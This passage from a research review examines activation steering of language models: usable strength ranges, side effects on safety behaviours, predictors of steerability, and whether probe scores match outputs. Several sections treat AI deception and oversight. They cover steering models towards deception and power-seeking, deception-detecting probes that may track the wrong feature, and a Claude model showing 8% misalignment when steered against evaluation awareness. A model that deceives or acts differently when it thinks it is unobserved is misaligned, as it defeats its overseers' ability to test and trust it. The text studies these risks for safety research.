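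A loss budget limits damage only on the benchmarks it includes. Raj took the settings chosen at the 3-point budget and tested them on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. The test used only 64 questions, so most individual results are imprecise, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall on their own.

A second test measured how well the steered models predict Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose by 6.6% on average. This increase grew with the size of the push relative to activation length, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

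Maths performance may drop more because the model has to write out its working while steering is on, and one bad step can spoil the answer. On the protected benchmarks, the model only has to compare options that the question supplies. If this explanation is right, a loss budget based on multiple-choice tests will miss much of the damage users would notice.

Free writing also revealed failures that a choice between two options cannot show. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, its replies to 7 of 24 prompts had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened on 5 of 24 prompts when he steered it towards hallucination. Across the four models, the judge's hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4 with steering in either direction, although one direction was supposed to lower it. General damage would raise the score in both directions, since a damaged model makes more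 things up.

Adding GSM8K to the budget would cover that loss but not others. The main weakness of the damage view is that the model can always get worse at something nobody measured. But a steering range with no limit has the same gap, and there it is harder to notice. The benchmarks should therefore resemble the intended use, including long written answers.

### Why response curves flatten or turn back

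Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the shape of the response curve with a simplified language model. In it, each context has its own vector, one matrix turns that vector into token scores, and training has fitted the data perfectly. Each token belongs to a single concept. Steering then changes every token's score by α times a fixed amount, which gives

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α M(z)) / S(α)

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and S(α) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z), the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability after contexts that show the concept minus its average after contexts that don't.

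A token gains probability as long as its M is higher than the average M of the tokens the model would currently write. That average rises as α grows, so tokens with a middling M gain at first and then lose to tokens with a higher one. An invented example with three tokens shows the effect:

| α | "joyful" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
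| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The curve for "happy" rises and then falls, while the total for the concept keeps rising and levels off near 100%. At α = 5 the concept score is almost perfect, but the text would be little more than "joyful" repeated. The concept score can therefore reach the top of its range at the same steering strength that makes the text collapse.

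The eleven real models in the study behaved similarly. The probabilities of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell, while those of a few kept growing until they dominated. For joy, the likely tokens at a very high steering coefficient included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The theory predicts that the curve for the whole concept will flatten, but measured curves sometimes fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the falls to steering strengths at which the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop. This made the models write degenerate text, in which the judge found less of the concept.

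They also worked out what a push costs in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Near α = 0 the increase is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ V α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model might write, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples the loss, while the effect on the concept roughly doubles. Halving a push from 1 to 0.5 would keep about half the effect at a quarter of the cost.

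Small pushes therefore have a large effect relative to the damage they do. Under Raj's strictest damage budget, no coefficient of 0.5 or more was both feasible and useful in 32 of 56 attempts. If damage shrinks as quickly as the formula predicts, a finer search might have found a smaller coefficient that met both conditions in some of those cases, with a correspondingly smaller effect.

The quadratic rule holds only for small pushes. For large pushes, the loss levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt and can't get much worse. All tested models showed both patterns on a million tokens of web text.

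Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts overall performance. Their theory assumes that the model already predicts its data perfectly, so any change must make it worse. The conclusion is also about average text prediction. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task, as the honesty results in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct suggest.

Their advice on choosing a strength, which is close to Raj's procedure, is to find the coefficient at which the text visibly breaks down, then look below it for the strongest effect on the concept within a limit on cross-entropy. Such a limit covers all kinds of text at once, but an average over web pages could hide a serious loss on something rare, such as medical questions.

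### How far the effect stays proportional to the push

Many people read a concept direction as a dial on which twice the push gives twice the effect. An online essay, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, estimates how far that holds. It approximates the model's loss along the direction with a slope g, a curvature c and a third derivative d:

L(α) ≈ L(0) + gα + ½cα² + ⅙dα³

Only the term gα is proportional to the push. The essay looks for the radius r at which the two later terms, taken at full size, reach a chosen fraction t of the first:

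½|c|r + ⅙|d|r² = t|g|

With g = 1, c = 2, d = 3 and the essay's default t of 0.5, the radius r is about 0.41. Beyond r, the curve may bend too much for steering to be safely read as a dial. Computing g, c and d takes about one pass of automatic differentiation each, so finding the radius for every direction in a study takes little compute.

The author tested the formula on eight small models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Pythia and Mamba families, with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Correlations between predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At the common multiplier of 1, the effect was no longer proportional to steering strength on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. A slope fitted through large coefficients, as in some older work, is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a small coefficient.

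This radius is a poor guide to the usable range, though, because the effect can keep growing after it stops being proportional, while the model still works well. One test used the radius to set the strength for unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge and keep general ability. The usual fixed strength, which was 3 to 54 times the radius, worked. The strengths based on the radius removed less of the knowledge and also reduced general ability below the required level.

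The radius did better at steering personality traits. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adaptive strength to the strongest fixed one for both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the count fell to 21, so the advantage depends on the judge model.

### Rescaling each trait to its own interval

A steering coefficient of 1 can be mild for one trait and far too strong for another. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) therefore find an interval [A, B] for each trait and relabel its ends as −1 and +1. Most of their work uses Llama 2 7B Chat, with checks on Qwen 3 8B.

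The interval has to contain zero. Its ends should be close to the lowest and highest points of the response curve, and the curve should climb steeply between them. With f for the behaviour score, the search minimises

Loss(A, B) = ½(|f_min − f(A)| + |f_max − f(B)|) + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A)) / (B − A))

The first part penalises an interval whose ends miss the extremes, and the second penalises a shallow slope. Ogasawara and colleagues set γ to 0.1 because larger values made the interval too short and smaller values made it include flat stretches.

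Suppose a curve has a minimum of −2 at α = −1 and a maximum of 2 at α = 0.5, with f(−0.6) = −1.9 and f(1) = 1. The interval [−0.6, 0.5] has a loss of −0.20, while [−1, 1] has a loss of 0.45, so the search selects the shorter one. Its lowest value is 0.1 above the curve's minimum, but it excludes the drop from 2 to 1 after the peak.

The real curve for power-seeking looked much like this. It flattened below about −0.6, peaked near 0.5 and then fell. A researcher who tried only −1, 0 and +1 would have gone past the peak and measured too small an upward range. Going past the peak could also explain why sycophancy in Llama 2 13B Chat showed no upward range.

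If the usable interval is [−0.8, 1.3], a single linear conversion to a symmetric scale puts the new zero at an original steering strength of 0.25, so the model is still being steered at zero. Scaling the negative and positive sides separately keeps zero as the unsteered model, which is the baseline.

Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for truthfulness, lower toxicity and less bias, and found that staying inside the interval made a large difference. The model chose the truthful answer on 63% of TruthfulQA questions without steering and on 43.5% with ordinary steering at a coefficient of 1. Keeping the steering inside the interval raised this to 54%, still below the unsteered score.

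A different way of applying the direction raised the score to 84%. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation, it moves each one to a chosen position along the direction:

x′ = x + (u·(t − x)) u

Here u is the concept direction scaled to length 1 and t is a target point between the means of the off and on examples. If the target position is 4, an activation at position 1 moves up by 3 and an activation at position 5 moves down by 1. The method doesn't push activations further if they already express the concept strongly, which may be why it avoids the loss.

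The search for the interval [A, B] uses only the behaviour score, so the interval is not a usable range. A model could lose ten points on maths at B without affecting the search result. Rescaling also removes information, because +1 means as far as the trait goes for every trait, whether the trait moves a lot or hardly at all. A paper that uses rescaled coefficients should therefore also report the original interval and the damage at each end.

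### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Capability benchmarks can't show whether steering that reduces one unsafe behaviour has made another worse. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 datasets in seven groups: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each experiment steered one behaviour and measured all the others.

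They call the unintended changes entanglement, and define it over the n datasets outside the steered group as

Entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also hides how the changes are spread across datasets. Entanglement is 10 if one dataset moves by 20 points and three don't move, and also if all four move by 10.

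Siu and colleagues found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour they steered. Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks could miss the largest changes and conclude that steering had almost no side effects.

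Some side effects of steering directly affect safety. Steering that made models answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong a conversation. Even steering with a harmless goal can make a model less safe. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given, one version of the model became less resistant to harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

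The changes were also hard to predict from one model to another. Steering against the same kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Even within Llama, one method aimed at unsupported claims reduced contradictions of the source text, while another increased them. Results were more consistent across different sizes of model in the same family. In Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, social behaviours were always the most sensitive to harmfulness steering.

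Entanglement can also improve a model's behavior. One method that made Llama and Qwen answer harmful requests also made them less likely to slip a change of opinion into a text they were rephrasing. On the political measure, neither direction is better, since Siu and colleagues simply chose to count left-leaning answers. To set a limit on damage, a developer would need to know which way each score moved and which way is worse.

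The obvious remedy is to add safety behaviours to the loss budget alongside MMLU and the other benchmarks. The capability margin would then be the lowest of perhaps twenty confidence bounds instead of three. With more bounds, it is more likely that one is low by chance, so the procedure would reject more harmless settings. Larger test sets would fix this, but they would require running many more questions for every coefficient.

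### Forecasting and removing side effects

Raj tested whether the angle between two concept directions predicts how steering one affects the other. A reliable prediction would save a lot of testing. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the other six at seven depths in four models, for 1,176 measurements in all. Every push was one fifth of the typical activation length. The cosine similarity of two directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed side effect and 0.04 with its size regardless of sign.

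Similarity is therefore a weak predictor of which way another behaviour will move and tells us almost nothing about how far. Depth was more informative, with side effects averaging about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model and 1.6 or less at the other six depths. Fifteen of the 21 layers that Raj's procedure chose for the Llama and Mistral models are at that depth. The layers where steering works best may also have the largest side effects, which is another reason to consider damage when choosing the layer.

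Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, forecast damage from the activations themselves. With x for the original activation and x′ for the steered one, their estimate is

damage = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text, so it gives more weight to directions the model uses heavily. If Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a push of length 1 does 9 units of damage along the first direction and 1 unit along the second. Two pushes of equal length can do very different amounts of damage, and measuring them by the class gap or the fraction of activation length would miss this difference.

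On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this estimate had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. However, damage tends to grow with any measure of how hard the push is. In Raj's experiments, the length of the push alone had a rank correlation of 0.82 with language-modelling loss. Comparing pushes of equal length would show how much the matrix adds beyond length.

Nguyen and colleagues also use the estimate to choose the steered activation. They hold its length and its alignment with the concept direction fixed, then search for the version with the lowest estimated damage. This gives each of the model's other features weight in proportion to how much the model uses it. A safety behaviour that rarely comes up in ordinary text would get little weight, so a developer who wants to preserve it would need to add it to the matrix.

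Another approach is to steer the model only on inputs that seem to need it. Siu and colleagues tried this conditional steering, along with a filter that discards any setting that changes next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. For harmfulness, conditional steering was as effective as steering with no filter and had fewer side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias look much like the harmless instructions used to set the trigger for steering.

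Ogasawara and colleagues try to separate two traits by controlling both at once. Warmth and sycophancy are a natural test because a developer might want a model that is kind to users without agreeing with their mistakes. Steering against sycophancy lowered it from 85% to 46% but also cut warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding ordinary steering towards warmth raised warmth only to 30%.

Their method gives each trait its own coordinate and solves for both positions together, so that setting one trait doesn't move the other off its target. Warmth then reached 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. This clearly improved on adding two vectors, though the model still lost nearly a third of its original warmth. The training data contained very few examples that were warm without being sycophantic, and Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that the examples mix the two traits. If so, improving the examples might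 help more than refining the geometry of the method.

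## The view that a measured range is local to its test conditions

Sceptics expect that a usable range a developer finds often won't hold for other prompts, other concepts or the next model. They point out that averages hide wide variation, and that attempts to predict this variation have had mixed success. They also doubt that a steered model shows how the same model behaves without steering.

### Prompts that steering moves the wrong way

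Tan and colleagues fitted straight lines to propensity curves in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and also looked at individual inputs. Steering towards a behaviour made the model less likely to show it on some inputs, which researchers call anti-steerable.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, counted them in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets on the model's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. For each prompt x they compute

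m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The answer y⁺ shows the behaviour and y⁻ doesn't. A prompt is anti-steerable if m falls when the researchers steer towards the behaviour.

Steering at layer 13, mostly with a coefficient of 1, raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of prompts, similar to the share Tan and colleagues had found. The share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

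An average can hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. If steering raises m by 3 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three, the average rises by 1.8. A developer steering against deception would then be making the model more deceptive on those three prompts.

Steering probably backfires visibly on fewer than a third of prompts, because the one-third figure includes tiny falls, such as from 6 to 5.9, that would leave the model's answer unchanged. The figure also comes from one model and from questions with two fixed answers.

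Braun and colleagues also built their directions from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. No kind clearly steered better than the others. Yet some directions built from the same questions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Two teams could therefore measure similar ranges for sycophancy while pushing the model in different directions, with different side effects.

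### Variation between concepts, coefficients and models

Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a steered model still writes sensible text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* by generating 1.4 million steered replies from three small models. They combined 150 concepts with 50 everyday prompts and steered at many strengths, using two kinds of direction.

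GPT-5-nano labeled each reply as understeered, oversteered or successful. An understeered reply lacks the concept, an oversteered reply no longer answers the prompt coherently, and a successful reply shows the concept and still answers the prompt. On a sample of 600 replies, these labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83). The success rates below exclude prompt-concept pairs that succeeded without steering.

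| Model and direction | Surface features | Conversational habits | Personas and topics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, difference of means | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logistic regression | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, difference of means | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, logistic regression | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, difference of means | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
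| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, logistic regression | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% | 18.4% |

The rates seem to average over every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a developer who tuned the strength would succeed more often. The differences between columns are more informative. Steering succeeded about half as often for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, as for conversational habits, such as asking a clarifying question, so a range measured for one kind of concept is a poor guide to another.

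The steering strength that worked also varied by model and method. In the Qwen and Gemma models, logistic directions needed coefficients about 20 times as large as those for difference-of-means directions. In the LLaMA model, logistic directions needed coefficients less than a twentieth as large as in the other two models. Much of this variation could come from differences in scale, since the length of a logistic direction depends on its training setup.

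Fan and colleagues found that results also varied between prompts, though less than between concepts. Units can't explain this variation, because the steering direction is the same for every prompt. It affects the steering range, which comes from the highest and lowest points of a curve averaged over prompts. Suppose the model shows the behaviour on one prompt 80% of the time at a coefficient of 1 and 20% at a coefficient of 3, while on another prompt the rates are reversed. The average is 50% at both coefficients, but choosing the coefficient separately for each prompt would give 80% on both. An attacker who can retry may therefore exceed the top of the published range.

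Safety-relevant behaviours may be among the easier ones to raise. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. Misalignment behaviours, such as deception and power-seeking, averaged 71.3 with steering and 69.4 with a prompt asking for the behaviour. Impersonations of public figures averaged 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

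The steered replies were also much less coherent, averaging 49.3 against about 88 with prompting, and less relevant, averaging 44.0 against about 80. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above the prompted score, but general damage to the replies may account for some of that rise, as it may have in Raj's tests.

### Predicting steerability from activations

This variation would matter less if developers could predict it from a quick measurement, and Braun and colleagues found two promising predictors. The first is the average cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the overall direction, which is high when the pairs point the same way. The second is how far apart the on and off activations are along the difference of means, relative to their spread. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable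 prompts.

Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and the trait score under steering. Across their 50 behaviours, separation explained 0.2% of the variance in the score. With 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the strong correlations other researchers report.

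One such correlation comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, who divide the squared gap between the classes by the variation within them:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of on + total variance of off)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If the class means are 4 apart and each class has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 16/16, or 1. With the same gap and a variance of 32 in each class, it falls to 0.25.

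They tested the ratio on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they compared it with the slope of the average m against the steering coefficient. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. When they pooled the models, the correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for either layer or dataset.

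A test on artificial activations suggests why the ratio works. Bhattarai and Alhanai mixed one known concept direction with many overlapping ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the known direction. So when the ratio is low, a small steering range may mean that averaging produced a poor direction. The gains on the 512 concepts from reading a different token fit this explanation, although real concepts may not have a single true direction.

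*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) bases its predictor, A_lin, on the model's output instead. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. A_lin is the share of prompts for which the correct next word then has the highest score. Computing A_lin requires no training.

The reasoning is that the conversion C is roughly linear, so for an activation h and an added direction d

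C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering should therefore raise a word's probability if the direction itself converts into a high score for that word. In Gemma-2-2B, A_lin peaked at 41% for Europe versus Asia, and steering raised the target word's probability by 20 percentage points. For ancient versus modern, A_lin was zero and steering had no effect. Across about two dozen such pairs in five models, the rank correlation between peak A_lin and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91.

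### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Models | Predictor | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Separation between positive and negative examples | Judge's trait score for written replies | −0.05 |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Six models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Class gap relative to noise | Slope of answer preference against coefficient | 0.69 to 0.82 |
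| Billa | Five models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Logit-lens accuracy | Largest rise in one word's probability | 0.86 to 0.91 (rank) |

The studies measure different things, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bas and Novak describe their predictor both as a difference between activations and as a difference between the examples' trait scores. If it is a difference between trait scores, their result provides no evidence about activations.

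If it is the first, the missing noise term could explain part of the discrepancy. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared gap alone on their persona datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with steerability was −0.03, compared with 0.70 for the full ratio. Its rank correlation was still 0.49 in that model, compared with −0.12 for Bas and Novak's measure. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the squared gap alone predicted steerability fairly well, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.72.

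The outcomes differ too. Longer directions have a stronger effect at the same coefficient, so they tend to have steeper slopes. Length is also part of the ratio, which could inflate the ratio's correlation with the slope. In Bas and Novak's experiment, trait scores rose and then fell as the coefficient grew. A longer direction would raise scores before the peak and lower them after it, and the two effects could cancel out. Length is unlikely to explain everything, because the average cosine similarity, which ignores length, predicted the slope almost as well as the ratio did.

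Billa's predictor is very close to what it predicts, since both concern the score of a single word, whereas deception in a long reply can't be checked by looking at one word. The strong correlation also depends on carefully matched concepts. It was 0.18 and not statistically significant across a more varied set of tasks, and it rose above 0.8 only when every concept had two answers, similar numbers of examples and consistent templates.

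Many of the matched concepts also had an A_lin near zero and no steering effect, which makes the correlation look stronger. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in the two smaller models most affected by this and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three, with 9 to 14 concepts in each model. Steering can also fail when A_lin is fairly high. For odd versus even numbers, A_lin was 0.27, but the direction scored more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd", and steering did almost nothing.

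Ordinary probes did not help choose a layer. Billa trained logistic regressions that exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a trained classifier can almost always find some direction that separates two groups. The ratio and Braun and colleagues' measure are stricter because they measure separation along the direction used for steering.

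One result counts against this view. A_lin measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B, so a concept that is easy to steer in one model tends to be easy to steer in another, at least for one-word answers.

None of these studies predicts a steering range in written text. The obvious next test is to compute the signal-to-noise ratio for each of Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours and compare it with the largest change from the baseline that leaves the replies coherent. That would show whether the better predictors also work for written text, where the range is harder to predict.

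### Why single prompts are harder to predict

A predictor that works well across a dataset may still fail on individual prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A model can represent more independent concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Moving one prompt's activation to a state that expresses the target concept therefore changes several concepts at once.

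Suppose the required move is (4, 0). It could be the sum of (2, 1) from the target concept and (2, −1) from another concept, or of (2, −1) from the target concept and (2, 1) from the other. Now add a steering vector of (3, 1). Its first entry helps in both cases. Its second entry has the same sign as the target concept's second entry in the first case and the opposite sign in the second, even though the required move is the same in both.

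The required move determines the size of this sideways push, but not whether it helps. Gao and colleagues argue that this is why researchers can estimate how steerable a concept is overall but not what steering will do on a single prompt. Their proof assumes that concepts combine by addition, which may be only approximately true of real models.

The limit applies to predictions made from activation differences alone, before anyone steers. Fan and colleagues predict better by steering briefly first. They generate the first few tokens with steering on, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the two runs' activations across layers. A set of decision trees then uses this comparison to predict whether the full reply will be understeered, successful or oversteered.

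For difference-of-means directions, the predictor's macro-F1 was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 new ones. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each outcome equally. The predictor identified 87% to 93% of oversteered replies but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as understeered.

Fan and colleagues used a predictor to try the most promising strengths first, and achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. A developer could use such a predictor to choose a strength for each prompt, but the steering range would then depend on both the direction and the predictor, and would need to be measured again.

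### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Steering may also show what a model can be made to do without showing what it does by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Their theorem states that steered activations are almost surely ones that no prompt can produce. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it cannot produce every possible activation.

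The proof starts from the fact that prompts are made of whole tokens, so their activations form a list of separate points in a continuous space. For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, let

g(Θ) = ‖activation of s′ − steered activation of s‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights. The two activations match only if g is zero. Mishra and colleagues assume that the model is built from real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough for a power series to describe them around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g isn't zero. Randomly initialised weights therefore have zero probability of producing a match, and an earlier result lets them extend this to models trained for a finite number of steps.

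The result covers difference-of-means directions, even though these also depend on the weights. Someone could design a vector that makes the activations match at one token, but they would almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem covers exact matches but not near-matches. If natural activations were the whole numbers on a line, a random push from 3 would have no chance of landing exactly on another whole number, but it could land at 4.0001. The theorem also applies to a push a billionth as long as a typical activation, which would hardly ever change a word of the output. It doesn't cover the rounding that occurs when a computer stores numbers with limited precision.

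Their experiments add some evidence about distance. They steered three models of 0.5 to 1.2 billion parameters against refusal and towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then searched the whole vocabulary, token by token, for a prompt that would reproduce the activations. The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token whenever the activations were steered. The tokens that came closest to matching the steered activations mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced the usual unsteered reply.

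This search only considers prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried adding up to 64 example exchanges before the request. With enough examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A long prefix could change activations regardless of its content, so the distance is hard to interpret. Still, the experiment shows that a prompt can produce similar behaviour without reproducing the steered activations.

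Even if no prompt can produce the same activations as steering, a prompt might still produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if no prompt could produce the steered behaviour, which goes further than their proof. Someone estimating risk therefore can't treat the steering range as an upper or lower bound on what prompts can do.

### Removing a direction to see whether the model uses it

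Detection and steering both leave open whether a model relies on a direction. A probe might detect deception through something that merely accompanies it, and a strong enough push might change the output by a route the model never normally takes. A stricter check, proposed for safety probes, is to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour drops. For a direction u of length 1, the rule is

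x′ = x − (x·u) u

Steering tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, while removal tests whether the component along it is necessary.

A direction can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a model represents each reply as two numbers. Its deception depends only on the first, and the second measures how formal the text is. In the training examples, the deceptive replies happen to be more formal, so the average honest reply is at (0, 0) and the average deceptive reply is at (1, 3). The difference of means, (1, 3), detects deception well on similar examples. Adding it also raises the first number by 1, so steering works.

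An informal deceptive reply sits at (1, 0). Removing the direction moves it to (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of what drives the deception. The probe was mostly detecting formality, and neither the detection score nor the steering test showed this.

The results of removing a signal can also be hard to interpret. The behaviour may persist because later layers rebuilt the signal from other information, or drop because the removal damaged the model in general.

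The check matters most for monitoring. A developer who relies on a probe to warn of deception needs to know that the probe tracks whatever makes the model deceptive. Steering can reduce deception even if the steering direction doesn't track that cause, though a direction that includes many unrelated features will probably have more side effects.

### Control directions matched for size and side effects

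Billa measured how much steering disturbs Gemma-2-2B in general by how far it changed next-word probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts, this disruption had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the length of the concept's steering direction. A concept with a long direction could therefore appear to have a wide steering range mainly because steering along it disturbs the model more.

Random directions of the same length are the simplest control. Suppose steering raises the deception rate, as measured by a judge, from 10% to 40%, and random directions raise it to 25%. Half of the 30-point increase could then come from general disturbance.

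A random vector may disrupt the model less than a real steering vector of the same length, which would make the real one look more specific than it is. Raj's controls matched for disruption are fairer, and fewer settings passed against them than against the controls matched for length.

The number of controls also matters. A concept direction no better than random would still beat all 20 random directions by chance once in 21 attempts. Researchers who test many concepts and layers need more than 20 controls for each, or they will mistake some chance results for real effects.

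### What this means for a steering control

Supporters of steering can reply that a control doesn't need to imitate a prompt. If a developer deploys a model with steering switched on, steered activations produce its replies, so the developer needs to know whether steering reduces deception on the prompts users send without unacceptable side effects. The theorem doesn't count against such a control. Variation between prompts does, and the developer can only deal with it by testing on prompts like those the model will receive.

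The objection is stronger when researchers use steering to learn how a model behaves naturally. Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness, for example, are meant to show what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test. Mishra and colleagues cite a trial in which steering against evaluation awareness in a Claude 4.5 model produced an 8% misalignment rate, compared with almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. The model can misbehave when steered this way, but 8% may not be its misalignment rate in real use.

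Testing the unsteered model on more realistic prompts would help settle this. If misbehaviour also rises when the prompts give no sign of a test, the steering result probably reflects the model no longer suspecting that it is being tested. If misbehaviour rises only under steering, the steering itself may be the cause, or the model may still have recognised the realistic prompts as a test.

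## Whether the probe's reading and the model's output move together

A probe's score is the easiest measure of how far steering has moved a concept, but it can badly overstate the effect on what the model writes. If researchers steer along the probe's direction, the score has to rise. Researchers who measure both the score and the output have often found that the score moves much further.

### Why the score has to rise

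For a logistic probe with weights w, a push of length α along the probe's own direction changes the score from g to

g′ = g + α‖w‖

With ‖w‖ = 2, a push of 5 raises the score by 10, even if the text stays the same.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use this equation to choose the steering strength. RAPTOR is a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights, which they tune separately for each layer. To steer towards a concept, they look for the smallest push that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999, which corresponds to a score of about 9.2:

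α = (9.2 − g) / ‖w‖

An activation with a score of −0.8 needs a push of 5 if ‖w‖ = 2. An activation that already scores above 9.2 gets no push.

They tried this with truthfulness, hate speech, sarcasm and the sentiment of film reviews, steering both towards and away from each concept. The probe's reading reached its target in every one of about 12,000 combinations of layer and prompt, which confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about the model's behaviour.

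Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the text separately. They gave the model 100 neutral film-review prompts, three times each, and a judge scored the replies without knowing which method had produced them. Steering raised the strength of the target sentiment from 1.74 to 2.88 out of 10, about 14% of the possible increase. Directions from an older method, with the strength set by the same rule, raised it to only 2.14. The judge's scores therefore distinguish the two methods, which success on the probe can't do because the rule guarantees it for both.

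Even the modest rise to 2.88 may be overstated. It covers only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method's output passed a validity check, so it may leave out many cases where steering broke the text. The judge also scored overall steering success, and gave unsteered text 5.61 and steered text 6.05, so most of the steered text's score doesn't come from steering.

In one of their examples, steering pushed the probe's probability of hate speech to at least 0.9999, but the model wrote a sentence praising diverse perspectives and an inclusive society. A developer who looked only at the probe would have recorded the steering as a success, though a single example can't show how often such mismatches happen.

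### Readable signals that barely move behaviour

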